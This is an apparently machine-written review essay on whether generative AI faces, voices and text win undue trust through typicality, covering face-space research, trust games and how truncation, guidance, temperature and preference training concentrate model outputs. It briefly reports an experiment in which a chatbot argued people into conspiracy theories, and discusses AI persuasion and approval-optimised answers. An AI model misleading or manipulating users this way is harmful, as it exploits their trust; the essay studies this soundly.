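# Whether generative AI produces faces, voices and text that people trust too readily, and what this means for manipulation

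## The hypothesis and the ideas it rests on

Generative AI models learn from large collections of human-made examples and then produce new items of the same kind, including text, speech and realistic images of people who do not exist. In 2022 the psychologist Sophie Nightingale and the computer scientist Hany Farid reported, in *Synthetic Faces Are More Trustworthy Than Real Faces*, that people shown a mixture of real faces and faces from the image generator StyleGAN2 rated the artificial ones slightly more trustworthy. They suggested that this is because artificial faces tend to look more like the average face, and people trust average faces more.

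The averageness explanation came after the result. Scientific American's *Humans Find AI-Generated Faces More Trustworthy Than the Real Thing* quotes Nightingale as saying that the two researchers had expected artificial faces to earn less trust. In an interview for SYFY WIRE's *You know the future is dangerous when you can trust deepfakes*, she called averageness a hypothesis and added, "The synthesis techniques favor an average face." Trust ratings alone cannot confirm it, since something else could have raised them. If the hypothesis is right, it has wide implications, because AI material would win trust as a by-product of how the models work, without anyone having to design it to.

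Nor need it stop at faces. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, argued that image generators lean towards the commonest patterns in their training data, and thought that the same might hold for text from ChatGPT and artwork from DALL-E. (They wanted to know why people take artificial faces for real ones, which is a different judgment from trust.) Carried over to voices and text, and followed through to its consequences, the conjecture becomes a chain of four claims:

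1. Generative models concentrate their outputs: what they produce varies less than the human material they learned from.
2. Concentrated outputs are more typical, that is, more representative of their kind.
3. People give typical items higher trust judgments.
4. Higher trust judgments make people easier to influence.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. A model might produce the same few odd-looking faces repeatedly, so that its outputs are concentrated but not typical. People might trust typical faces more than unusual ones but show no such preference for prose. They might also rate a face as trustworthy and still not hand over any money. The evidence therefore comes from several fields. The theory of generative models and measurements of their outputs help show whether those outputs are concentrated and typical. Psychology experiments test whether people trust what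 is typical, while persuasion experiments and fraud records help show whether that trust changes what people do. Studies that compare AI items with human ones directly, such as Nightingale and Farid's, can show that AI material earns more trust, but they don't establish the steps in between.

A chain like this also weakens as it gets longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that artificial faces are half a standard deviation more typical than real ones, that each standard deviation of typicality adds 0.3 standard deviations of rated trustworthiness, and that each standard deviation of rated trustworthiness adds 0.3 standard deviations to the amount people will lend. If these effects are linear and artificial faces affect lending in no other way, they attract 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045 standard deviations more money. An experiment would need about 15,000 participants to detect that difference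 reliably, though it might still matter to a fraudster with a million fake profiles.

### Generative models and post-training

*If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) compares popular and textbook definitions of generative AI. In most of them, the outputs should resemble the training data without duplicating it, and users can often steer the outputs, for instance with a written prompt. Most generative models approximate a probability distribution p(x), where x might be a photograph of a face, and make new faces by sampling from it. A perfect model would produce unusual faces exactly as often as they occur in the training data. The hypothesis depends on real models producing them less often than that.

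StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of model trained using two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers z into a complete image, x = G(z), and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real photographs. Training uses the discriminator's output to adjust the generator so that its next images are harder to tell from photographs. The discriminator is not needed after training. The finished generator makes each image in a single pass from new random numbers (Chen, 2026, *How Generative Models Generate*).

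Diffusion models, central to more recent advances in image generation, work by removing noise. During training, the developers add known amounts of random noise to real pictures, and the network learns to predict what they added. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network's predictions to remove it a little at a time until an image emerges.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In training, developers adjust the model so that it gives high probability to the token that came next in a large collection of human writing. WaveNet, an audio generator that Chen describes, produces sound in the same way, one waveform value at a time.

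Tewari compares these families by when they use randomness. A GAN uses random numbers once, at the start. A diffusion model starts with random noise and often receives more as the noise is removed. A language model uses randomness each time it chooses a token. Whoever runs the model can reduce the randomness at these points, for example by restricting a language model to its few most likely tokens, and this is one way concentration arises.

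A language model that has only learned to predict text is a poor assistant, so developers train it further before release, a step called post-training. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, illustrates this with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Human labellers first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learned to imitate those answers. Labellers then ranked the model's own answers, and a separate "reward model" learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the developers adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The labellers preferred the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT learned the preferences of only about forty labellers, most of them English speakers.

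### Face-space

Testing whether artificial faces are more average requires a definition of "average", which psychologists often take from a theory of face recognition. In 1991 Tim Valentine proposed, in *A Unified Account of the Effects of Distinctiveness, Inversion, and Race*, that people encode each face as a point in a space whose dimensions are the ways in which faces differ. He did not specify the dimensions, but *Face-space* (Valentine, Lewis and Hills, 2014) mentions head height, distance between the eyes, age and masculinity as candidates. The average face of the relevant population lies at the centre of the space, where faces are densest. A face near the centre is typical, and one far from it is distinctive.

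Faces can be compared on just two dimensions, the distance between the eyes and the length of the face, both measured in standard deviations from the mean. A woman whose eyes are 0.3 units further apart than average and whose face is 0.4 units shorter sits at (0.3, −0.4), half a unit from the centre, so her face is typical. A man at (2, 1.5) is 2.5 units out, and people who have met him will probably remember him. A generator that halves every deviation from the mean would move him to (1, 0.75), which is 1.25 units out and about as far from the centre as people's faces are on average. Concentrating faces in this way makes them more typical. But a generator that learned only from people with wide-set eyes might place all its faces close to (2, 0), where they would hardly vary but would be more distinctive than most human ones.

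The flat picture misleads in one respect, as Valentine and colleagues warn, drawing on an analysis by Burton and Vokey. With two dimensions, plenty of faces lie near the centre. With many dimensions almost none do, because hardly anyone is average in every respect at once. If there are n independent dimensions, nearly all faces lie about √n standard deviations from the centre. (For 1,000 dimensions that comes to about 32, and the figure of 1,000 that Valentine and colleagues print must be a slip.)

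Even a mild pull towards the mean could help the hypothesis, by making artificial faces more typical than almost any real one if it acts on every dimension at once. With 100 dimensions, real faces lie about 10 units from the average face. A generator that shrinks every deviation by a fifth puts its own faces about 8 units away, and only about one real face in five hundred is that close. These numbers are only indicative, because they assume that facial dimensions are independent, which they surely are not.

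According to *The role of expansion and adaptability of face-space for individual differences*, a person's face-space depends on the faces they have seen, and even a temporary change in what they look at can shift it for a while. The centre of a generator's face-space depends on its training data, and Miller and colleagues estimate that about 69% of the faces in StyleGAN2's training data are White. So a face that is average for the model may be less average for a viewer who grew up in Seoul or Lagos.

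Valentine built the theory to explain recognition. It predicts, for example, that people will confuse typical faces with one another more easily than distinctive ones. It does not mention trust, so connecting typicality to trust takes a further argument, usually about familiarity. *A Face to Love or Trust* quotes Sofer and colleagues, who argue that typical faces feel familiar and that people like familiar faces more and judge them safer. However, *The Nonlinear and Gender-Related Relationships of Face Attractiveness and Typicality* reports that although trust judgments generally peaked around the average face, the faces people trusted were not always typical.

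Typicality applies fairly well to voices, since researchers can measure pitch and other properties and calculate an average. It is harder to apply to text, because the usual measure is the probability that a language model assigns to the text, and models tend to give high probability to their own writing. A finding that AI text is "typical" can therefore be close to circular, unless the researchers use a different model or ask human readers.

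### Trust judgments, reliance and deserved trust

Suppose a woman receives a message from a financial adviser with a pleasant portrait attached. If someone asks her how trustworthy he looks and she answers five out of seven, that is a trust judgment. If she sends him her savings, that is reliance. Her rating may have little to do with whether she sends the money, and neither affects how much trust he deserves, which depends on whether he is real, honest and competent.

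People's trust in an AI can differ from how much trust it deserves. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants talked to an AI that argued for a conspiracy theory and others to one that argued against it. Trust in generative AI rose in both groups, but it rose more among those the AI had misled (0.52 points on a seven-point scale) than among those it had correctly informed (0.37 points). The difference is small, and the researchers had not registered the comparison in advance. It may also have arisen because participants had picked theories they already half believed, so the misleading AI was agreeing with them.

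People trust something too readily when they judge it more trustworthy, or rely on it more, than the source deserves. A higher trust rating for AI material does not show this by itself. The matter is less clear-cut with faces, because a stranger's portrait is weak evidence of honesty whether or not the stranger exists. Someone who rates an artificial face slightly higher than a real one may be making much the same mistake about both.

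Claims about influence also need separate evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies of AI persuasion generally measure how far people agree with a statement before and after they read AI text or talk to a chatbot. In one study, people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions moved by 17 percentage points after they talked to an AI system and by 9 after they talked to another person. Better arguments could produce this large difference without any change in how much people trust the source.

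As a working definition, manipulation is influence on a person's beliefs or choices that exploits a weakness in their judgment instead of giving them good reasons. This leaves open whether anyone must intend the influence, and competing definitions differ on that point. It matters a good deal when people trust AI-generated faces, voices or text that nobody designed to win their trust.

### Rival explanations

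If people do trust AI items more than human ones, typicality is only one possible cause. The training data may also have been flattering. Stock photographs show well-lit people with pleasant expressions, and studio recordings feature clear, practised speakers. Even if a model reproduced the full variety of such material, its outputs would still look and sound better than a random sample of the public. Researchers can test for this by comparing the model's outputs with human material from the same source.

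Under approval optimisation, by contrast, people would tend to like a model's output, typical or not, because developers had trained the model towards what people like. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) says that preference fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses people's choices between answers, aims to align a model's outputs with behaviour that people prefer or that meets a task's objectives. People may like an answer without being better informed by it. Türkoğlu cites an experiment in which training on selected conversations raised a model's conversation scores, as judged by GPT-4, but hardly changed its scores on a knowledge test.

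AI pictures may also do well because people select the good ones, both when they post them and when they run experiments. Miller and colleagues note that the artificial faces in Nightingale and Farid's set had been screened for obvious faults, and that those in a study by Tucciarelli and colleagues had been picked for their realism. An advantage that comes from selection should shrink when researchers take a model's outputs at random.

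The strength of each rival explanation depends on the case. Approval optimisation can hardly explain the result that prompted the conjecture, because StyleGAN2 learned from a discriminator rather than from human ratings. Flattering data is also a weak explanation, because Nightingale and Farid took their real faces from Flickr-Faces-HQ, the same collection used to train StyleGAN2, so any flattery in it should have made real and synthetic faces alike seem more trustworthy. Selection remains possible. The order is nearly reversed for chatbot answers, where approval optimisation is the strongest rival because developers have trained chatbots on people's preferences.

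## Psychology experiments: whether people trust what is typical

The third claim in the chain is that people rate typical items as more trustworthy. Psychologists can test this without AI-generated material, and have done so most thoroughly with faces. The claim holds up fairly well for faces, although typicality is only one of several things that make a face look trustworthy. It holds up much less well for voices.

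### Average faces and attractive faces

The research grew out of work on beauty. Langlois and Roggman (1990), in *Attractive Faces Are Only Average*, digitised photographs of faces, averaged them mathematically and asked adults to rate the attractiveness of the originals and the composites. They used three samples of male faces and three of female faces. Raters found the composites more attractive than almost all the individual faces used to make them, and composites made from more faces were rated more highly. Face-space may explain why the number matters, because if faces scatter randomly around the centre, an average of 16 lies only about a quarter as far from it as a single face does (1/√16).

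However, averaging photographs also smooths the skin and evens out asymmetries, and people may like the result for those reasons. Smoothing can't be the whole explanation, because people also prefer composites of line drawings, which have no skin texture, to the individual drawings. The average face is also not the most attractive one possible. Earlier research had found that exaggerating how very attractive faces differ from the average makes them even more attractive. DeBruine, Jones and colleagues (2007) followed this up with five experiments in *Dissociating averageness and attractiveness* and concluded that attractive faces are not always average.

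Judgments of how trustworthy a face looks overlap heavily with judgments of how pleasant it looks, as Oosterhof and Todorov (2008) showed in *The functional basis of face evaluation*. They asked 55 people to describe faces in their own words, sorted most of the descriptions into 14 traits, and had 327 people rate photographs of expressionless faces on traits such as attractiveness, aggressiveness and responsibility. They then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated ratings. The first dimension ran from traits people dislike to traits they like, and accounted for 63.3% of the variation in the average ratings. Trustworthiness ratings correlated at 0.92 with this dimension even when the researchers left them out of the calculation. Someone who rates a stranger's portrait for trustworthiness is therefore mostly reporting how good or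 bad the face looks overall, so a set of faces rated "more trustworthy" may just look more pleasant.

Oosterhof and Todorov then had 29 people rate how trustworthy 300 computer-generated faces looked, and worked out which change of shape raised the ratings most. Exaggerating that change made the neutral faces look happy, and exaggerating the opposite change made them look angry. The researchers explain this by saying that people overgeneralise from expressions, and so treat someone whose mouth turns up at rest a little as if that person were smiling. In a further experiment with 17 raters, faces kept gaining trust as they were moved past the neutral midpoint towards happiness, although the gains shrank. So a face can look more trustworthy as it moves away from the average, if it moves towards happiness.

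### Typicality against attractiveness

In *What Is Typical Is Good*, Sofer, Dotsch and colleagues (2015) tested whether trust follows typicality or attractiveness. They blended a typical face, averaged from 92 faces in the population they were studying, with an attractive one, averaged from the 12 most attractive women's faces in an existing collection. This gave them a series of eleven faces, in steps of 10%, from one composite to the other. A few dozen women students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem rated the faces from 1 to 9, some for attractiveness and others for trustworthiness. Attractiveness ratings kept rising towards the attractive end, while trustworthiness ratings were highest around the typical face.

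A regression on these results gave R² = 0.99, which measures how closely a curve fitted 22 averages, one for each face on each type of judgment. Averages hide nearly all the disagreement between raters, and a high R² doesn't mean that the effect was large or show how much more any one person trusted the typical face.

The result also did not hold up when students at Stanford showed the same faces to 95 people in the United States. Attractiveness again rose, by about 2.3 points from one end of the series to the other, but trustworthiness hardly changed and, if anything, rose slightly away from the typical face. Replications often fall short like this. *Improving the Replicability of Psychological Science Through Pedagogy* reports 11 student replications of findings from the 2015 volume of the journal that published Sofer and colleagues' experiment. The effects were typically smaller than the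 original ones, and the most common outcome was partial support for the original finding.

One plausible excuse in this case is that the "typical" face was typical of young Israelis, while most of the American raters were White. Sofer and colleagues had reason to expect that to matter. For *For Your Local Eyes Only* (2017), they showed people in Japan and Israel faces that ranged from a typical Japanese face to a typical Israeli one, and people in each country trusted their own country's typical face more. Favouritism towards one's own group could explain that preference, but it less easily explains the second study, in which faces ranged from unattractive to attractive with a typical face in the middle. Among faces from their own culture, participants most trusted those near the typical one, but for faces from the other culture their trust also depended on attractiveness, more so for the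 Japanese participants than for the Israelis.

An experiment that changed which faces viewers had seen, instead of altering the face they judged, gives better evidence that typicality itself affects trust. PsyPost reports that participants in the experiment, which involved Todorov, saw hundreds of faces and judged their trustworthiness and other traits. The faces they had been looking at affected which ones seemed typical to them, and they judged the typical-seeming ones more favourably. If people come to think better of a face because of the other faces they have seen, its skin, symmetry and expression cannot explain the change.

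### How much typicality matters in ordinary faces

Leger, Dong and colleagues (2023) used unaltered photographs in *Assessing the roles of shape prototypicality and sexual dimorphism*, because composites and morphs exaggerate differences that are small in ordinary photographs. The 100 photographs showed young White adults with neutral expressions, and 400 people had each rated either the 50 men or the 50 women for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale. The researchers used 132 landmarks on each photograph to calculate how far the shape of the face was from the average for its sex. Trust ratings were 0.142 points lower for each standard deviation further from the average, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.24.

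The correlation between how typical a face's shape is and how much people trust it on average is about 0.26, so typicality of shape accounts for about 7% of the differences in trust between faces. This effect is small, but other proposed cues predicted trust less well. Earlier experiments with manipulated images had suggested that people trust feminine-looking faces more, but Leger and colleagues found no significant effect of masculine or feminine shape.

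Trust probably falls faster the further a face is from average. Ryali, Goffin and colleagues (2020), in *From likely to likable*, combined people's ratings with a statistical model of faces and found that trust rose linearly with a face's log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. In a face-space with independent, normally distributed dimensions, the log likelihood of a face at distance d from the centre is a constant minus d²/2. Moving a face from one unit out to two therefore lowers its log likelihood by 1.5, while moving it from three units out to four lowers it by 3.5. On this account, people trust faces near the centre about equally and trust outlying faces much less.

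Trust depends on more than a face's distance from the average, since Oosterhof and Todorov's happy-looking faces were trusted more the farther they were from it. A simple formula can account for the effects of both distance and expression. Suppose that x measures how far a face lies from the average along some line, and that trust is T = ax − bx². The term bx² is the penalty for being unusual, and ax is the benefit of whatever else changes along the line, such as a hint of a smile. Trust peaks at x = a/(2b). If nothing else changes, a is zero and the average face is trusted most.

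In *The Nonlinear and Gender-Related Relationships of Face Attractiveness and Typicality*, Li and Liu made 20 men's faces symmetrical, gave them the same skin, and morphed each one towards the average face and beyond it. Over all 20 series, trust ratings from 40 people peaked within 4% of the average face. In the series built from the most trusted man, however, the peak lay about 31% of the way from the average face to his. The more people trusted an original face, the further the peak shifted towards it (r = 0.65).

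Li and Liu also compared typicality with attractiveness as predictors of trust. Typicality predicted trust better among faces that people distrusted or felt neutral about, while attractiveness was the better predictor among faces they trusted. This fits the steep penalty for outlying faces and what Leger and colleagues call the "anomalous-is-bad" stereotype, the habit of attributing bad character to people who look unusual. Looking typical may do more to prevent distrust than to increase trust. If so, a generator that rarely produced odd-looking faces would have a higher average trust rating because fewer of its faces would be distrusted, even if none looked more trustworthy than the most trusted real ones.

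### Voices

Early research on averaged voices seemed to match the findings on averaged faces. Bruckert and colleagues (2010) blended recordings of different speakers and found that the more voices a blend contained, the more attractive listeners rated it. Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025), in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, doubt that averageness explains such results. Blending tends to raise the harmonics-to-noise ratio, the amount of clear tone in a voice compared with breath and roughness. Since hoarseness, stress and age appear to lower that ratio, an averaged voice may sound healthier and calmer as well as more typical.

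Jaggy and colleagues therefore used unblended recordings. They measured typicality with a neural network trained to recognise whether two clips come from the same speaker. The network turns each clip into a "voiceprint", a list of 256 numbers. The similarity of two voiceprints u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v/(|u||v|), which ranges from −1 to 1. A man's typicality is his average similarity to all the other men in the collection. In the fourth experiment, the researchers picked 100 male speakers, aiming for ten from each of ten bands of typicality. 98 German listeners rated clips of up to five seconds for likeability and trustworthiness.

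Typicality made no detectable difference to likeability and next to none to trust. The median listener's trust ratings correlated with typicality at 0.04, which accounts for less than 0.2% of the variance. For the middle half of listeners, the correlation lay between −0.03 and 0.09. Jaggy and colleagues report that their model explained 21% of the variance in trust ratings, but that figure includes differences in how generously listeners rated overall. When they averaged the ratings within bands, as the face researchers usually do, they found no significant effect.

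Resemblance to the listener mattered more. In the fifth experiment, 93 listeners recorded themselves and then each rated 100 speakers of their own sex, ranging from very unlike them to very like them. The median correlation between similarity and trust was 0.16, and the correlation was positive for at least three-quarters of the listeners. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fitted curve for trust rose from 0.50 for a speaker with no similarity to the listener to about 0.61 for one with a similarity of 0.5.

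Typicality may have predicted trust poorly because voiceprints capture only part of what people hear. In the first experiment, the median listener's judgments of how alike two voices sounded correlated at 0.37 with the cosine measure. A rough measure weakens correlations, so the true link between typicality and trust may be stronger than 0.04. Yet the effect of resemblance to the listener still showed up with the same measure, even though it matched people's judgments less well there (0.11). A lack of variation in typicality is a better explanation for the weak result. A voice's average similarity to everyone must vary less than its similarity to one person, and Jaggy and colleagues concede that they may have had too few very typical and very atypical speakers. Their clips also differed in recording quality and in what the speakers were saying.

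If the result stands, it is a problem for the idea of trust by default. A speech generator could drift towards typical voices without anyone intending it, but it could hardly come to sound like each listener unless someone had collected recordings of them and tuned it to match.

### Processing fluency

Psychologists who look for a single cause of all these preferences often point to processing fluency, which is how easy something feels to take in. Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people claims such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background, and people judged the easily read ones true slightly more often. Repeating a statement also makes people more likely to believe it, probably because it is easier to take in the second time. This effect is much better established. In a meta-analysis of 51 studies by Dechêne and colleagues (2010), people rated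 repeated statements truer than new ones by about half a standard deviation.

The argument for a common mechanism is that people process typical items easily because they have met many things like them. The ease feels like familiarity or mild pleasure, and because people can't tell where the feeling comes from, they attribute it to the item. They then judge a face to be attractive or trustworthy, or a statement to be true. *The 'Averageness Hypothesis' of attractiveness* describes the version for faces, in which the visual system processes average faces most easily because they are closest to people's mental picture of a face.

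Ryali and colleagues put a similar idea in terms of information theory. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for an item of probability p, so an item that is four times as probable needs two fewer bits. If the brain codes faces efficiently, typical faces need fewer bits, and people like what takes less effort to process. The same reasoning applies to prose, since people read predictable words faster, and it may partly explain why raters prefer familiar text when they help to train language models.

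Parts of this argument have support. In an experiment in *The Role of Familiarity for Representations in Norm-Based Face Space*, 24 people rated familiar faces as more trustworthy than unfamiliar ones, and the difference was large (d = 0.91, or nine-tenths of a standard deviation). Fluency also helps explain why faces midway between two categories lose some of their attractiveness when people have to decide which category they belong to. These faces are average in one sense, so averageness alone cannot explain the loss, but they are hard to classify.

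But people don't always believe statements that are easy to process. Unkelbach (2007) gave people practice on statements in which the easy ones were mostly false, and they went on to judge easy statements false. People apparently learn whether ease indicates truth, and in ordinary life it usually does. Readers who came to associate smooth prose with machine-written spam might learn to distrust it in the same way. The statement experiments also measure belief in a claim, and someone can believe a claim without thinking any better of whoever made it.

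Voices are the hardest case for the fluency account to explain. If people trust what is easy to process, they should trust typical voices more, but Jaggy and colleagues' listeners barely responded to typicality. A defender of the account could reply that people find their own voice the most familiar, so a voice resembling it is easy to process. Jaggy and colleagues prefer social explanations, for example that people think well of themselves and therefore of anyone who reminds them of themselves. Their experiments cannot show which explanation is right, because they did not measure how easily listeners processed the voices. Without that measurement, the fluency account can be made to fit almost any pattern of ratings, which weakens it as an explanation of this one.

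### Conduct and accuracy

Researchers use the trust game to test whether faces affect what people do when they have something to lose, and not just how they rate the faces. One player receives some money and decides how much of it to send to another. The experimenter multiplies that amount, usually by three, and the second player decides how much to give back. The second player can keep it all, so the amount sent shows how much the first player relies on them. Rezlescu and colleagues (2012) found that players sent 42% more to partners with trustworthy-looking faces when they had no other information. When they also knew how their partners had behaved in the past, the difference fell to 6%. A stranger's face therefore seems to matter most at first contact. The experiment tested faces that look trustworthy for any reason, so it doesn't show how much typicality alone increases the amount sent.

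In another trust game, people more often entrusted money to a partner whose portrait the experimenter had blended with their own. The effect doesn't seem to depend on liking the face more, since *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?* reports that self-resemblance made no significant difference to likeability ratings.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mostly correlational. Sutherland and Young (2022) cite studies in which the apparent trustworthiness of faces predicted consumers' choices and online lending. Leger and colleagues cite a study of convicted murderers in Florida, in which those whose faces raters found less trustworthy were more likely to have been sentenced to death. Jurors and lenders see much more than a face, and some of that other information may correlate with how trustworthy the face looks, so these results don't establish that the face affected the decisions.

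The effect of a trustworthy face can also disappear when people consider particular acts. In *The effects of facial appearance on measures of generalized trust*, Robbins and Grigoryeva (2024) showed each of 5,001 US adults one of five sets of six faces. They asked, hypothetically, how far each person would trust these strangers to keep a damaging secret, repay a $1,000 loan, look after a child and give advice about money. People who saw the faces that earlier raters had scored as most trustworthy answered much like those who saw faces with neutral scores, and so did people who saw AI-generated faces. Only the faces with the lowest scores drew noticeably less trust, so here too an untrustworthy face had a larger effect than a trustworthy one.

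This matters because faces reveal little about character. *Understanding evaluation of faces on social dimensions* (2008) noted that people infer personality from faces despite little evidence that they do so accurately, and in 2022 Sutherland and Young still described the accuracy of such impressions as limited at best. People form these impressions after as little as 38 milliseconds, according to research that Oosterhof and Todorov cite, and their average ratings are highly consistent. That consistency doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, because raters who share an idea of what a normal face looks like, and a habit of seeing smiles in resting features, will tend to agree about a stranger whether or not they are right.

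## Theory: why generative models favour typical outputs

The first two claims in the chain are that generative models concentrate their outputs and that this makes the outputs more typical. Most of the concentration comes after basic training, from settings that people use to get cleaner outputs and from further training on human preferences. Basic training itself leaves language models and diffusion models with, if anything, slightly too much variety, even though common things appear more often than rare ones in the data.

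### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Training adjusts a model's distribution q to match p, the distribution the data come from. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which depends on the order in which one takes the two distributions. The forward KL divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

In words, it goes through the data and averages the logarithm of how many times more probable each item is in the data than under the model. The reverse KL divergence averages over the model's own outputs instead:

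KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)]

Suppose half the portraits in a collection show smiling people and half show serious ones. A model that makes only smiling portraits has an infinite forward divergence, because it gives zero probability to something that occurs. Its reverse divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. Another model makes 45% smiling portraits, 45% serious ones and 10% with three eyes. Its forward divergence is about 0.11, but its reverse divergence is infinite, because it makes portraits that never occur in the collection. Minimising forward KL therefore penalises leaving things out, and people call it "mass-covering". Minimising reverse KL penalises outputs that don't belong, and a model can do well on it by producing only a few common kinds of output, so people call it "mode-seeking" (a mode is a peak of the distribution).

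Language models learn by maximum likelihood, which means making the training text as probable as possible. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, shows that this is equivalent to minimising forward KL. The divergence is the average of log p(x), which does not depend on the model, minus the average of log q(x) over the training text, so training can reduce it only by raising the second average. Basic training is therefore not mode-seeking. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) explains why it may even spread probability too widely. The penalty for an observed word is −log q, which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so it is safest to leave a little probability on words that hardly fit. Much the same applies to diffusion models, because the noise prediction they learn is closely related to maximum likelihood.

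Real models don't follow the theory perfectly. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trained 10,000 small GPT models on each of several artificial languages whose true variety was known, and found that models could be either less or more varied than the language. Also, the labels "mass-covering" and "mode-seeking" describe models that are too simple to fit the data. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that a flexible enough model can closely match a complicated distribution by minimising either divergence.

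GANs such as StyleGAN2 are an exception because they do not learn by maximum likelihood. The generator only has to fool the discriminator, which it can do without ever making some kinds of face. "Mode collapse" means that a model covers only a few of the peaks in its data. Researchers first noticed it in GANs, according to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026). So a face generator may lose some variety during training, before anyone adjusts its settings.

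### Truncation in face generators

StyleGAN2 does not turn its random numbers z straight into an image. One network converts z into a second list of numbers, the code w, and another makes the image from w. Codes far from the mean code m stand for combinations of features that were rare in the training data, and the generator often draws them badly because it had few examples to learn from. People who want clean images therefore use truncation, which pulls every code towards the mean before the generator makes the face:

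w' = m + s(w − m)

When s = 1 the faces don't change, and when s = 0 they are all the same. When s = 0.7, every code moves 30% closer to the mean, so one that was 10 units away ends up 7 units away. The variance falls by 51%, because it depends on squared distances and 0.7² = 0.49.

Truncation is the closest thing in generative modelling to the mechanism that the hypothesis needs. It makes faces less varied and moves them towards a real average, and people use it to avoid malformed images, without considering trust. The effect could be large. If distances in face-space shrank as much as distances between codes, then in the earlier example with 100 independent dimensions, artificial faces would lie about 7 units from the average face instead of 10. Only about one real face in 200,000 would be that close.

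Codes need not correspond to facial measurements in any simple way, so the face made from the mean code need not be the mean of the faces. Researchers also choose the value of s, which sets how strongly codes are pulled toward the mean. Two experiments with "StyleGAN2 faces" may have used quite different values, and their faces would then differ in typicality even though the same model made them.

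### Guidance in diffusion models

Diffusion models have no mean code to pull towards, and their training discourages them from leaving out unusual faces. It is therefore tempting to conclude that diffusion faces escape this kind of compression. That may be right for a model that someone samples without further adjustment, but people usually run text-to-image systems with guidance. At each step of removing noise, the network makes one prediction of the noise with the prompt, e₁, and another without it, e₀. The program then uses

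e = e₀ + g(e₁ − e₀)

With g = 1, this is just the prediction for the prompt. A larger g exaggerates whatever difference the prompt made. Ho and Salimans, who introduced the method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), found that stronger guidance gave better-looking images with less variety. Widely used software for the image generator Stable Diffusion sets g to 7.5 by default.

Guidance narrows the range of outputs in a different way from truncation. It roughly amounts to sampling an image x with probability proportional to p(x | prompt)^g × p(x)^(1−g), which favours images that are much more probable with the prompt than without it. Suppose that broadness of smile has mean 0 and variance 4 across all portraits, and mean 1 and variance 1 across portraits that fit the prompt "a friendly woman". If both follow bell curves, guidance with g = 3 produces portraits with mean 1.2 and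 variance 0.4. The variance is 60% lower than among real portraits of friendly women, and the average smile is broader.

Faces from diffusion models can therefore cluster tightly without being average. People might still trust them, since Oosterhof and Todorov's raters trusted faces more as their expressions moved from neutral towards happy, but the cause would be the exaggerated smile.

The prompt can also narrow the range of outputs. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial image services often have a language model expand the user's short request into a detailed caption before generating the image. If the language model writes much the same caption each time, the images will be alike however varied the image generator is. When Geng and colleagues made the captions more varied, the images became more varied too.

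### Temperature and nucleus sampling

The simplest ways to concentrate generated text on likely outputs involve changing how the program picks each token. Temperature, T, raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three possible next words have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at very low temperatures the program picks the first word almost every time. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold and drops the rest. With a threshold of 0.9, the third word is dropped and the other two probabilities are rescaled to 0.67 and 0.33.

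People use these settings because of the hedging described above. A language model spreads some probability over thousands of words that don't fit, and one bad word can spoil everything after it. *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization* (2023) similarly argues that, when quality matters, a decoder should minimise reverse KL divergence to the model's distribution, which concentrates output on the distribution's peaks and avoids its unreliable tail.

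Small losses at each token compound. If a cutoff removes a tenth of the acceptable continuations at each of 50 points in a text, the model can still produce only about 0.5% of the acceptable texts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for every method that keeps only the top-ranked tokens.

They also show that reversing these settings does not undo the concentration. In the 14 language models they studied, a few acceptable tokens held most of the probability, and the other acceptable ones were scattered among unacceptable ones far down the ranking. Raising the temperature therefore produces nonsense before it adds much variety. If this also holds for current chatbots, most of their concentration lies in the probabilities themselves. Many users could not change the temperature anyway, since Geng and colleagues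 found that the interfaces for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 do not allow it in thinking mode.

### Preference training

Those probabilities change during post-training. Let r(y) be the rating that the reward model predicts for an answer y. Developers adjust the language model's distribution p to earn high rewards without drifting too far from its starting distribution p₀. In symbols, they maximise

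E[r(y)] − b·KL(p‖p₀)

where E[r(y)] is the average reward of the model's answers and b sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Each answer contributes r(y) − b log [p(y)/p₀(y)] to this total. That equals −b log [p(y)/(p₀(y) exp(r(y)/b))], so the objective is, apart from a constant, −b times a reverse KL divergence. It is greatest when the divergence is zero, which happens when

p\*(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(r(y)/b)

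*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets this as updating a prior belief, p₀, using the reward as evidence. It also warns that maximising reward without the penalty makes the distribution collapse.

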